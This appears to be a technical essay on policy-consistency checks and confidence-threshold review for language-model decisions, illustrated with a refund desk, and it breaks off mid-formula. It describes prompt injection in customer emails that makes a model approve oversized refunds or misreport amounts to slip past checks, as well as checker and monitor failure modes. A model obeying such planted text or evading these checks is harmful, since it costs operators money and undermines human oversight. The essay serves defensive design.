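# Policy-consistency checks on model decisions: the attacks they block and the ordinary errors that pass

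## Structured decisions, written policies and human review

Software increasingly lets a language model choose an action from a fixed list (approve, deny, refer to a person) under a written policy. A policy-consistency check is a program that tests, before the decision takes effect, whether the policy permits that action given the facts stated in the model's answer. Operators usually also have the model report a number for its confidence, and they send cases with a low number to a human reviewer. The two safeguards catch different mistakes, which matters when an operator who has added the check wants to cut back on human review.

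### A refund desk

*TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service desk where a model reads each customer's email and picks Approve or Manual Review. The model may approve one-time service-fee refunds of at most $5. Anything else, including larger refunds and other forms of compensation, needs manual review. Under this policy, a request for $3 qualifies for approval and a request for $10 goes to a person. A request for $200 also goes to a person, even when the email contains an instruction to skip the checks and approve it.

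Two options are enough to run the desk, but they leave little to check because the word "Approve" doesn't show how the model interpreted the request. Suppose the model instead returns four fields: a decision, an amount, a refund type and a confidence. A good answer to the $3 email would be "approve, 3.00, service fee, 0.96". If the model answers the $200 email with "approve, 200.00, service fee, 0.97", one line of code can compare the amount with the $5 limit and hold the payment.

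### Structured outputs and typed decision models

The four-field answer is a *structured output*, an answer in named fields with permitted values, which a program can read without interpreting prose. A general language model can produce one if the software around it blocks, at each step, every word fragment that would break the required format. Engineers call this constrained decoding. OpenAI offers a feature named Structured Outputs, and according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API*, OpenAI's documentation directs developers to that feature when they need a format of their own design.

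*Typed decision models* don't generate text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes them by three properties. First, the caller supplies the possible answers with each request, and the model distributes probability over exactly those answers. Second, the model can take several questions about the same input in one pass, answering each without using its answers to the others. Third, the model outputs the probabilities themselves, which other software then ranks or compares with a threshold.

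The best-known model of this kind is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026. Its basic question types are a Choice among named options, a Score on an ordered scale, and a Noul, which is the probability that a statement is true. By the vendor's figures, Jev answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens (word fragments), with no charge for output. Similar products followed within weeks. OpenAI previewed its Decisions API on 29 September, opened a public beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). Cloudflare, Perplexity and Microsoft also released decision models, and Beno (2026) tested 22 hosted models from 15 vendors in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*.

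Few of these techniques are new. Tang and Zheng trace them to earlier classifiers that scored labels by their probability, to constrained decoding, and to the "reject option", an old statistical method that lets a classifier decline to answer. In the 28 early papers they reviewed, the typed format itself showed no accuracy advantage over comparable ways of reading probabilities off a language model. The review covers only the first nine days after Jev's release, so the finding may not last.

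At the refund desk, a text-writing model can fill in any dollar amount, but if the operator simply asks it for a confidence, it writes that number just as it writes the amount. A typed decision model computes its probabilities directly but can't return an amount the caller didn't anticipate. The operator would have to handle the amount another way, perhaps by asking separately whether the email requests more than $5.

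### What a fixed list guarantees

A fixed list of answers guarantees the form of the answer. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the model never makes type errors and "can't" hallucinate. The first claim follows from the design, since a model that can return only Approve or Manual Review will not return a third action. The second holds only in the narrow sense that the model writes no text in which to make things up. It can still wrongly return Approve for the $200 email, because Approve is a permitted answer. Xu and colleagues point out that an action can come from the supplied set and still violate the policy. The usual tests also miss this error, since most security benchmarks for language models judge generated text or executed actions, and here the wrong decision has a valid format.

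Adding fields does not fix this by itself. In "approve, 200.00, service fee", each value is acceptable in its own field, but the combination breaks the policy. A typed decision model answers each question separately, so its fields can also contradict one another. For the same email, it may return Approve for the decision and a high probability that the customer wants more than $5. A program detects the contradiction only if someone has written code to compare the fields. In TypeSafe's own refund example, as described in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether the customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary application code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit.

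### Confidence and the review threshold

Comparing the amount with the limit doesn't show whether the model understood the email, so operators use the model's confidence to judge that. The *review threshold* is the confidence below which a decision goes to a person. In an example from TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of a double charge, and the model assigns the message to billing with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93. The program forwards the message automatically if the confidence meets the threshold and otherwise shows it to a member of staff. Loosening the threshold means lowering it, which sends fewer cases to review and raises the *automated share*, the fraction of cases that the system carries out on its own.

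TypeSafe's published guidance varies with the task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, cite a banking example from the company's documentation that defers to a person below 0.5 and approves a transfer only above 0.9, and a routing example that uses a threshold of 0.8. For yes-or-no questions, they describe sending a middle band of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.7, to human review and settling the rest automatically. None of these thresholds guarantees accuracy in a particular setting, and developers can test the model on their own data before choosing one.

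It helps to know what the number is. For a Choice among *K* options, *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula, in which *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the top option:

$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

The confidence is 0 when the probability is split evenly among the options and 1 when it is all on one option. With two options, Approve and Manual Review, a probability of 0.95 gives a confidence of 0.90. With four options, a probability of 0.925 gives the same confidence, so an operator who adds options without changing the threshold lowers the probability needed to meet it. The confidence is calculated by rescaling the model's own probability, without a second reading of the email.

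TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Calibration may not hold when the input changes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that a threshold that met its target accuracy on clean text missed it on noisy text, and customers' emails are usually noisy.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested something close to Manual Review by adding an option to hand the question to a stronger model and a sentence asking Jev to choose it when unsure. On real tasks, Jev chose the option for 1.6% of items, and for only 3 of the 40 that it got wrong. Its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones on those tasks, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. At the refund desk, Manual Review is therefore best understood as the model's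 classification of a case as one that the policy sends to a person. The threshold, which is outside the model, has to catch cases where the model has low confidence in its own reading.

### Manipulated decisions and honest errors

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that a language model is supposed to treat as information, such as an email or a web page. The model may then follow those instructions instead of the operator's.

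A *manipulated decision* is a wrong decision caused by text that an interested party placed in the model's input. One example is approving the $200 refund because the email said to skip the checks. The text can also be a bad argument for the wrong answer or the stated opinion of a third party, both of which Hu and colleagues tested. An *honest error* is a wrong decision on an input that nobody tried to manipulate. For example, a customer writes that the company "took $4 again", meaning a subscription charge, and the model files it as a service fee. The model returns "approve, 4.00, service fee, 0.84". Each value is permitted and the combination satisfies the policy, but the decision is wrong because the fields misdescribe the case.

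A check of this kind compares the answer with the policy, without access to what the customer paid for. It works well against the $200 email because the sender wants more than the policy allows, and the excess appears in the amount field if the model reports the amount faithfully. A sender who gets the model to record the wrong amount or type may get past the check. Honest errors don't tend to exceed the limit, so a misread $4 charge can pass because it is well within the policy.

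Confidence works better against ordinary errors, but not when they come from out-of-date input. On synthetic logs, *What Can't Jev Decide?* measured how well each of 11 models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as before. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 when the model itself made the mistake, and from 0.18 to 0.66 when the mistake came from an out-of-date summary in the input. In the second case, seven of the 11 models scored below chance, meaning they tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A refund desk that gives the model an out-of-date account summary can therefore expect confident mistakes even without an attack.

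### Four outcomes and one accuracy figure

Every decision that meets a safeguard ends in one of four ways.

| | The safeguard lets it through | The safeguard blocks it or sends it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision is wrong** | Wrong decision passed: the desk pays a $4 subscription charge back as a service fee | Wrong decision stopped: the desk holds the $200 refund |
| **The decision is correct** | Correct decision passed: the customer gets a $3 service fee back at once | False alarm: the same $3 refund waits for a clerk because the confidence was 0.72 |

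A safeguard's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a safeguard that stopped every decision would catch all the wrong ones. Beno reports the two rates separately for models that judge coding agents' actions against policy rules. With one-sentence rules and a shared introduction, Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of the hazards and would have interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. After Beno added examples and counterexamples to the rules, it caught 98.2% of the hazards and interrupted 4.8% of the harmless actions. The first version's catch rate looks respectable, but few people would probably have tolerated so many interruptions for long. Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately, and Hu and colleagues count flooding human reviewers, by lowering the confidence of correct answers, as a goal in its own right.

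Overall accuracy counts manipulated approvals and honest errors alike. Two refund desks that each decide 50 of 1,000 emails wrongly, before any check, are both 95% accurate. At one desk, 45 of the mistakes are manipulated approvals of large refunds and five are honest errors over small sums. At the other, the proportions are reversed. A rule that holds every approval above $5 could remove most of the first desk's mistakes but would leave nearly all of the second desk's.

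A single accuracy figure also hides manipulation when it is rare. Hu and colleagues found Jev 92.9% accurate on their unaltered questions and 53.8% accurate on the manipulated versions. If one email in a hundred were manipulated, those rates would give an overall accuracy of about 92.5%. An operator could easily put that drop down to chance, even though nearly half of the manipulated emails would lead to wrong decisions. This estimate is rough because the 53.8% covers only questions that Jev had answered correctly before the attack.

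Suppose the refund desk reviews everything below a confidence of 0.9 and then adds the $5 rule. Bad $200 refunds stop going out and measured accuracy rises a little, but the clerks still have a queue of small claims, most of which they approve. The operator would like to lower the threshold to 0.8. If a check catches manipulated decisions, may the operator review fewer cases? The lower threshold would let through the $4 subscription charge, which has a confidence of 0.84. It used to wait for a clerk, who could look up the account, but now the desk would refund the charge without review.

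## Writing a policy as checks on structured answers

Whether the operator may review fewer cases depends partly on what the check can detect. The way the check is written determines much of this before anyone runs an experiment. The $5 rule covers only one condition of the refund policy. A fuller check covers every condition, takes some facts from the company's records instead of the model's answer, and specifies what to do when a fact is missing.

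### From a sentence to single obligations

The refund desk's policy lets the model approve only one-time service-fee refunds of at most $5. The person writing the check starts by splitting this policy into conditions that can each be true or false on their own. An approved refund must be at most $5, it must be for a service fee, and the customer must not have had a refund before.

The last obligation is ambiguous. At this desk, "one-time" means no earlier refund, but it could also describe a fee that the company charges only once, such as an activation fee. The author has to ask the policy's owner which meaning applies, because the code will use the same one every time.

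Longer procedures can be split in the same way. *trajectory-judge* (2026) breaks an online retailer's refund procedure into eight obligations. One is to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised. Another is to verify who the customer is before acting on the order. To test this, a program needs a log of the steps, not just the final answer.

Each obligation then becomes an implication from the decision to a fact:

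```
approve  implies  amount <= 5.00
approve  implies  refund_type = service fee
approve  implies  earlier_refunds = 0
```

An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side is false. An answer of Manual Review therefore satisfies all three rules whatever the facts, so a model that sent every email to a clerk would never break one. That suits this policy, which permits approvals without requiring them. If the company had also promised to refund every qualifying fee, the author would need a rule from the facts to the decision, or the check would miss every wrongful refusal.

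When a typed decision model answers yes-or-no questions, the rules can refer to those answers. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model turns a customer-service policy into one true-or-false expression for each action. Each expression is built from numbered questions about the case, and the model is instructed to leave out any question that the policy doesn't require.

### Where each fact comes from

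The author next ties each term to a field and decides which source fills the field.

| Condition for approval | Field | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The charge belongs to this customer | `customer` | The customer's verified login |
| The refund is at most $5 | `amount` | The billing record of the charge |
| The charge is a service fee | `refund_type` | The model's reading of the email |
| The customer has had no earlier refund | `earlier_refunds` | The refund ledger |

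A *protected field* holds a fact from a record that the interested party can't write to. At this desk, the amount, the customer's identity and the number of earlier refunds are protected. The refund type isn't protected, because the model has to infer it from what the customer wrote. The billing system stores amounts and dates but no category of charge. The model also has to identify the disputed charge, and its answer now includes a charge number for the program to look up.

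An example in *LedgerAgent* (2026) shows what a protected field adds. A customer returning an order asks for the refund to go to a Mastercard, and the model proposes that refund. The card is a valid payment method on the customer's profile, so the refund passes a general check of payment methods. A second rule compares the destination with the order's payment history, which shows that the customer paid with a gift card. The program stops the refund before it runs and returns it to the model for revision, and the customer accepts a refund to the gift card. The rule uses fields that the system filled from its own lookups, so applying it doesn't require interpreting the conversation.

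A policy author can also write the permitted sources as rules. *ActGov* (2026) lists, for each argument of an action, the kinds of source that may supply it. For example, a discount link must come from the user's task or a trusted earlier result.

A fact isn't protected just because it is in a database. If customers can type a "reason for charge" on their account page and the billing system copies it, that field contains the customer's own text. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies the same caution to tools that AI agents use. It treats the provider's description of a tool as untrusted evidence, because the description may leave out what the tool actually does.

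### Exceptions, violations and missing facts

Exceptions come in two sorts, and the policy's author has to write them differently. Some tighten the policy, such as a freeze on accounts under dispute, and the author can add these as separate rules and apply the strictest result. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes such a scheme for a payment desk with three outcomes in a declared order: release, hold, block. Each rule or model can move a payment only towards block.

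Other exceptions loosen the policy. Suppose customers affected by a network outage may receive up to $10. A separate rule that allows $10 would have no effect, because the $5 rule would still hold the payment. The exception has to go inside the original condition, so that the program compares the amount with $10 for affected customers and $5 for everyone else. Letting the exception end the check early would be worse, because a customer with both an outage and a disputed account could then receive the money before the program checked for the freeze.

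Whoever writes the policy also chooses what happens when a rule fails. In *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026), a $60 refund against a refundable balance of $80 goes through if the checks on ownership, permission, currency and disputes all pass. If permission is unknown, the right answer is to ask for that information. A confirmed lack of permission leads to a denial, and a confirmed dispute freeze leads to human review. Asking makes sense when somebody can supply the missing fact. If the rules forbid a refund outright, a human reviewer could do little except confirm the refusal.

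A policy needs an explicit rule for missing facts because a check can otherwise pass when a fact is missing. In some programming languages, comparing a missing value with 5 gives "false". A rule that stops a refund when the amount is more than $5 would then let through a refund with no amount, while a rule that allows a refund only when the amount is at most $5 would stop it, even though the two rules give the same result whenever an amount is present. When the customer can supply the missing facts, the system can follow the scheduling assistant in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026), which acts only once every required field is confirmed and otherwise asks about all the unconfirmed fields in one question.

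Designers face a similar decision when the checker itself fails. A *fail-open* system lets a decision go ahead when the checker gives no usable result, and a *fail-closed* system stops it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) runs experiments with a model checker, a second model that judges whether an answer complies with the policy. An unreadable verdict counts as no objection, so that checker fails open. Handschuh and colleagues treat no response as a hold, which stops every payment during an outage. They also found a system whose code recorded an unreachable model as a "yes", an error that is easy to overlook because the log looks normal.

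### The refund rules in pseudocode

With those choices made, the refund rules are short.

```
REFUND RULES, VERSION 7

if decision is not "approve" or "manual review"    -> review
if decision is "manual review"                     -> pass

charge = billing record for the model's charge number
if no such charge exists                           -> ask the customer
if the charge belongs to someone else              -> block

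amount          = amount in the billing record
earlier_refunds = count in the refund ledger
if amount, earlier_refunds or refund_type missing  -> review

if amount > 5.00                                   -> review
if refund_type is not "service fee"                -> review
if earlier_refunds > 0                             -> review

otherwise                                          -> pass
```

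An approval that passes still has to meet the review threshold. If it does, the payment system refunds the full charge, using the same billing record as the rules.

These are hard rules, meaning code that always gives the same result for the same fields. They are also small enough to test completely. Once the program has found a charge belonging to the customer, each of the three remaining conditions can hold, fail or lack a fact. That makes 27 combinations for an approval, and exactly one should pass. *Signed but Not Safe* adds a second, independent implementation of its rules and tests that the two agree on every possible assignment of values in every task.

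Such tests show whether the code does what its author intended with the fields. The code can also misread the records. *Think Before You Act* has a language model write code that looks for policy violations in earlier lookups. A review step found code that treated the error message "User not found" as a user's record. Another possible bug was relying on a reservation that a later lookup had replaced. At the refund desk, a program that read a failed ledger lookup as zero earlier refunds would approve repeat claims whenever the ledger was down.

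Because the policy can change, the log should record its version number along with the model's answer, the facts from the records and the rule that fired. If the limit rises to $8 in June, a $7 approval in May was a violation under version 7 even though version 8 would permit it. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a programming recipe for content moderation, keeps the model's original verdict and reasoning inside the new result when a hard rule overrides the model. An auditor can then see that the model had classified a message as safe before the rule blocked it for containing an email address.

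### Five kinds of check

The refund rules mostly compare a decision with facts. A complete set of checks can use five kinds of comparison, and each lets certain wrong answers pass.

| Kind of check | Example at the refund desk | A wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | The decision is Approve or Manual Review | Approve, for a $200 charge |
| Decision against facts | An approval requires an amount of at most $5 | Approve, with a false amount |
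| One field against another | The charge is no later than the email | Two false dates in the right order |
| Answers to related questions | An approval doesn't accompany a "yes" to "Does the customer want more than $5?" | The same misreading in both answers |
| Extracted value against the source record | The amount in the answer equals the amount in billing | The right amount for the wrong charge |

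Checking that an answer is a permitted value is useful mainly when a model writes its answer as text or when software might alter the answer before it reaches the payment system.

Comparing one field with another requires no outside record. For example, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) checks in code that an invoice's line items add up to its total and that the invoice date precedes the due date. An invented invoice can pass these checks if its amounts and dates are consistent.

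Related questions are especially useful with typed decision models, which answer each question separately. Anyone who wants more than $10 also wants more than $5, so "more than $10" can't be more probable than "more than $5". If the model returns 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, at least one number is wrong, and the program can send the email to review without knowing which. Handschuh and colleagues describe another version, in which the program asks a model twice with the answers in swapped order and accepts the result only if the two replies agree. This detects a model that favours whichever answer comes first, but not a misreading that affects both replies equally.

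For extracted values, the choice of source matters more than how exactly the text matches. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* looks for each value in the source document, allowing exact matches, approximate matches and matches near the right label. Handschuh and colleagues have the model supply a verbatim quotation with each statement, and a program checks whether the quotation occurs in the document. On a refund email, either method would confirm only that the customer wrote the number, so a dishonest customer who wrote "$3" would pass. Handschuh and colleagues address this by limiting what each kind of source can establish, so that a chat can set a preference but only a certificate can establish a qualification. By the same principle, a refund check would take the amount paid from the billing record and use the email only to establish what the customer wants.

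### Four emails

The table shows how the refund rules handle four emails. One column is for when the amount comes from the model, and another is for when it comes from the billing record.

| Email and answer | Amount from the model | Amount from billing |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the email makes the model approve a $200 refund, and the model reports $200 | Review | Review |
| The same email makes the model approve and report $3 | Passes | Review |
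| An honest customer disputes a $3 subscription charge, and the model reads it as a service fee | Passes | Passes |
| A customer qualifies for a $3 refund, but the ledger shows an earlier refund that shouldn't count | Review | Review |

The $5 rule stops the first approval whichever source supplies the amount, because the model reports the $200 faithfully.

The second email does damage only if the check and the payment use different numbers. If the payment system pays the amount in the model's answer, a false "$3" costs the company $3. If it refunds the disputed charge in full, the check compares $3 with the limit, but the company pays $200. Taking the amount from billing prevents this, because the check and the payment system then use the same number. The attacker may still persuade the model to name a different charge, but the check then tests the amount of that charge, which is the one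 the company would refund.

With the third email, the amount is correct and the customer has had no earlier refund. Only the refund type is wrong, and the check has no other source for it. If the company added a category to each billing record, the program could catch this mistake, but not a related one in which the customer has both a $3 service fee and a $3 subscription charge and the model selects the wrong one. Every protected field would accurately describe the wrong charge.

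The fourth email produces a false alarm. The company once charged this customer twice by mistake and refunded the duplicate. A clause elsewhere in the policy says that corrections of the company's own errors don't count as earlier refunds. Nobody encoded that clause, so the check counts the refund and the valid claim waits for a clerk. Counting only refunds that weren't corrections would fix this, if the ledger records the difference.

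In all four cases, the check tests only whether the decision agrees with the fields, not whether the fields describe the case correctly. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, prove a formal version of this for their own rule-based checker. It raises no false alarms and misses no violations if its record of the organisation is complete and its rules encode the policy correctly, including the edge cases. In their tests the record was complete by design, but unencoded edge cases still accounted for all five false alarms and 24 of the 37 missed violations.

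### Facts out of sight and words without a measure

Wu and Gong use the term *policy-invisible violation* for an action that looks correct to the model but breaks a rule because of a fact the model can't see. In their example, a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The assistant finds a handbook, a guide to setting up software and a "Team Reference Sheet", and shares all three. The sheet is a staffing plan that the personnel department had temporarily placed in the folder, and only that department and managers may see it. The user meant no harm, and nothing in the file's name showed that it was restricted.

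Wu and Gong gave five models 60 tasks of this kind, and the models broke the policy in 286 of 300 runs. Adding the general rules to the instructions, but not facts such as who may see which file, reduced the violations to 122. That reduction is larger than one might expect without those facts, but it varied widely between models. One of the smaller models still broke the policy in 51 of its 60 runs. General rules can make a model more cautious about requests that sound risky, but the model can't apply a restriction missing from its input.

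At the refund desk, a model that reads only the customer's email has no information about earlier refunds. A program can look them up in the ledger, so the check can stop an approval that the model couldn't have avoided by reading the email more carefully. Wu and Gong let a rule return "unknown", as well as "holds" or "violated", when a fact might exist but isn't in the record. An unknown result leads to a request for clarification. This works only if the program can detect that something is missing. If a shop assistant gave an earlier refund in cash and never recorded it, the ledger looks the same as if there had been no refund, so neither the model nor the program can detect it.

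Vague terms cause a different problem. Suppose the policy allowed "reasonable" refunds instead of refunds up to $5. The policy's owner could replace "reasonable" with a number. That would make the rule testable, but it would exclude some reasonable claims for $6 and admit some unreasonable ones for $4. A list of criteria might fit better, though some of the criteria would probably be vague too.

The author could also add a yes-or-no field named `reasonable` for the model to fill in, and require a "yes" for every approval. This rule is easy to write and catches a model that approves a refund it has marked unreasonable. It doesn't independently test whether the refund is reasonable, because the same model fills in the field and makes the decision. For an independent judgment, a person or a separate model has to read the case.

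### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Checks can't enforce some policies, even with precise terms and accurate records. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits for monitors, programs that watch another program's actions and stop it just before it breaks a rule. A monitor can base its decision on what has happened so far and the next action, but not on what will happen later or what would have happened under other circumstances.

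Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, which are requirements that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates a safety property, the violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can repair it. Write σ for a run, *P* for the set of runs that comply, σ<sub>≤*i*</sub> for the first *i* steps of σ, and τ for any continuation. Then:

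$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

Schneider describes these monitors as *security automata*, which are diagrams of states with permitted moves between them. One example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state where both actions are permitted. Reading a file moves it to a second state where sending is not permitted, so an attempt to send stops the program.

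The "one-time" rule at the refund desk has the same form. Each customer starts in the state "no refund yet", and an approval moves them to "refunded", which doesn't allow a second approval. The refund ledger stores the state. Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to write to that state, so `earlier_refunds` is a protected field. If the desk kept the count in the model's notes, an email could cause the model to reset it.

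A promise that every valid claim will eventually be paid isn't a safety property, because the payment could still come no matter how long the customer has waited. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

A rule that the desk answer within three days is a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping actions. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refines the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can forbid a login for three time units after a failure because it controls the login, but it can't guarantee a delivery within three units of a request because it can't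 stop time from passing.

Fairness rules can be impossible to enforce with these checks for another reason. If the company requires that a customer's name have no influence on the decision, a single approval can't reveal a violation, because that depends on what the model would have decided had the name been different. Schneider found that a monitor can't enforce such requirements exactly, since they concern a whole set of possible runs. The company would have to test the model separately, for example by submitting the same emails under different names.

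Later work let monitors do more than stop the program. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes *edit automata*, which can replace, suppress or insert actions, so they can enforce some policies beyond safety properties. The refund check already replaces an action when it turns an approval into a manual review. It could also insert one by moving an email that has gone unanswered for two days into a clerk's queue, though the clerk would still have to answer it.

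Basin and colleagues call a monitor *sound* if it prevents every run that breaks the policy, and *transparent* if it never stops a run that complies. The refund check is both when judged only on its fields, but neither when judged on what really happened. It wasn't sound because it allowed a refund based on the misread subscription charge, and it wasn't transparent because it blocked a valid refund after counting a correction as an earlier one. Under the theory, closing that gap is up to the people who connect the monitor to the system. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one. A refund rule has the same weakness if staff software can also issue vouchers or waive the next bill, because those actions cost the company money without producing an "approve".

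### What the rules leave to the model

Some desks don't need a model if the author can write the whole policy as rules. For example, if customers chose the charge from a list on a web form and billing recorded the category of each charge, a short program could decide every refund under this policy. A language model would add cost and another source of error.

The desk in the example receives emails, and its billing records have no categories. Before any rule can apply, a model has to determine whether the customer is asking for a refund, which charge "that thing from last week" refers to, and whether that charge was a service fee. These three readings require judgment, but checking the limit, the ownership of the charge and the number of earlier refunds doesn't require a model. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) divides travel pricing the same way. Its language models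 extract information from informal orders and choose among set options, while ordinary code does all the arithmetic. A set of pricing rules must also pass automatic tests before it is used, and if it fails any of them, a person corrects it.

A capable model might apply three simple rules by itself, which would make the code unnecessary. Handschuh and colleagues found some support for this, since a reasoning model with the rules in its prompt did about as well as a combined system in conversations of up to 48 questions. They still recommend rules in code when some actions must never happen or when the operator needs a record of why each decision was made, and both conditions apply to a desk that pays out money in response to strangers' emails.

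Once code handles the limit and the ledger, the model can no longer cause a wrong payment by misapplying either. It can still cause one by misreading the email, and the rules will pass that payment if the misreading produces a small, first-time service fee.

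## The arithmetic of adding a check and loosening the review threshold

A refund desk that adds a check against its refund rules, and then sends fewer emails to clerks for review, may make fewer manipulated payments but more ordinary errors. The operator can calculate the number of each from a few rates.

### What passes both safeguards

A wrong decision takes effect only if its confidence meets the review threshold and its fields satisfy the policy-consistency check. Assume for now that clerks correct every mistake that reaches them. Then, for one kind of mistake:

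$$\text{passed} = N \times t \times k$$

Here *N* is the number of wrong decisions of that kind, *t* is the share of them that clear the threshold, and *k* is the share of those that also clear the check. The operator has to calculate this separately for manipulated decisions and honest errors, because all three numbers differ between the two kinds.

The share *k* covers only mistakes that have already cleared the threshold, so a team that tests the check on every wrong decision it can find measures a different share. Multiplying that share by *t* assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, meaning the check is as likely to miss a high-confidence mistake as a low-confidence one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for any number of layers. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*<sub>*i*</sub> and the layers fail independently, the attack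 succeeds with probability ∏*m*<sub>*i*</sub>.

### An invented desk with 10,000 cases

In this invented example, a larger desk decides 10,000 cases a month. In 100 of them, planted text causes the model to approve something it shouldn't. The model gets 3% of the other 9,900 wrong, which makes 297 ordinary errors.

The operator can choose a strict or a loose review threshold. The strict one sends 30% of ordinary cases to review and stops 70% of the honest errors and 40% of the manipulated decisions. The loose one sends 10% of ordinary cases to review and stops 30% of the honest errors and 15% of the manipulated decisions. Of the decisions that clear the threshold, the check stops 90% of the manipulated ones but only 10% of the honest errors.

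With the strict threshold and the check, 6 manipulated decisions (100 × 0.60 × 0.10) and about 80 honest errors (297 × 0.30 × 0.90) get through. The table gives the averages for all four settings.

| Setting | Manipulated decisions passed | Honest errors passed | All wrong decisions passed | Ordinary cases below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold alone | 60 | 89 | 149 | 2,970 |
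| Strict threshold with check | 6 | 80 | 86 | 2,970 |
| Loose threshold alone | 85 | 208 | 293 | 990 |
| Loose threshold with check | 8.5 | 187 | 196 | 990 |

At either threshold, adding the check reduces both honest errors and manipulated decisions. It can't add honest errors because it only stops decisions. The increase in honest errors comes from loosening the threshold. With the check in place, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one avoids about 1,980 ordinary reviews but lets through about 107 more honest errors and 2.5 more manipulated decisions.

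An operator who makes both changes at once could easily miss this. Moving from the strict threshold without the check to the loose threshold with it cuts manipulated decisions from 60 to 8.5, so a monthly report on blocked attacks would show a large improvement. But honest errors more than double, from 89 to 187, and the total rises from 149 to 196. The error rate among automated decisions rises only from 2.1% to 2.2%, because the desk now automates about 1,900 more cases, so a company with a target of at most 2.2% would still meet it.

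The check does justify a little less review. It stops a tenth of the honest errors that reach it, so the threshold could let through 99 instead of 89, and the desk would still pass only 89. The 1,980 ordinary cases between the two thresholds contain 119 honest errors. If those errors are spread evenly, letting through ten more means dropping about 165 reviews, a twelfth of the reduction in the example. The operator could do that without passing more honest errors than before the check was added.

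### Safeguards that miss the same cases

The example gives *k* directly. An operator may instead have two separate test results, showing that 60 of the 100 manipulated decisions clear the strict threshold and that the check, run on all 100, misses ten. These results don't determine how many decisions pass both. The number is about six if the failures are unrelated, ten if the model was confident in every decision the check missed, and zero if it was hesitant in all of them.

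The two safeguards are likely to overlap when they depend on the same reading of the email. Text that causes the model to label a subscription charge as a service fee puts a false value in the field, and the model may also assign high confidence to that value. A rule that takes the amount from billing doesn't depend on that reading.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards on AI agents' actions miss the same harmful actions. It tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four model checkers on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one checker missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, 1.4% of the harmful actions would have got past both, close to the 1.3% that did. For two checkers that each missed 10.5%, independent failures would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got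 through.

A correlation term accounts for the difference. If the safeguards miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> on their own, and φ is the correlation between their misses, both miss:

$$P = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When φ is 0, only the product remains. The 5.2% corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. Yang also converts the joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it, by dividing the logarithm of the joint rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric-mean miss rate. When a referral to a person counted as a miss, any two checkers were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules with one checker were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

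Improving one safeguard doesn't always improve a pair that includes it. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when tested alone. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three checkers had let through. A check can therefore do better in a vendor's standalone test without reducing the operator's losses.

Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the checkers, but the data were too sparse to establish independence. On another team's test set, where every safeguard missed most cases, the overlap between rules and checkers was about midway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. None of these safeguards was a confidence threshold, so a refund desk would need to measure the overlap itself by running both of its safeguards on the same emails. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes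 separate from joint testing of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Attacking each defence separately shows whether the same topics defeat both, but in a working system a single prompt faces all of them.

### When a saved review is worth an extra error

More honest errors may be an acceptable price for less review. Let *r* be the cost of a review, *h* the cost of an honest error that gets through and *a* the cost of a manipulated decision that gets through. With the check in place, the loose threshold is cheaper when

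$$1{,}980\,r > 107\,h + 2.5\,a$$

and without the check, it is cheaper when

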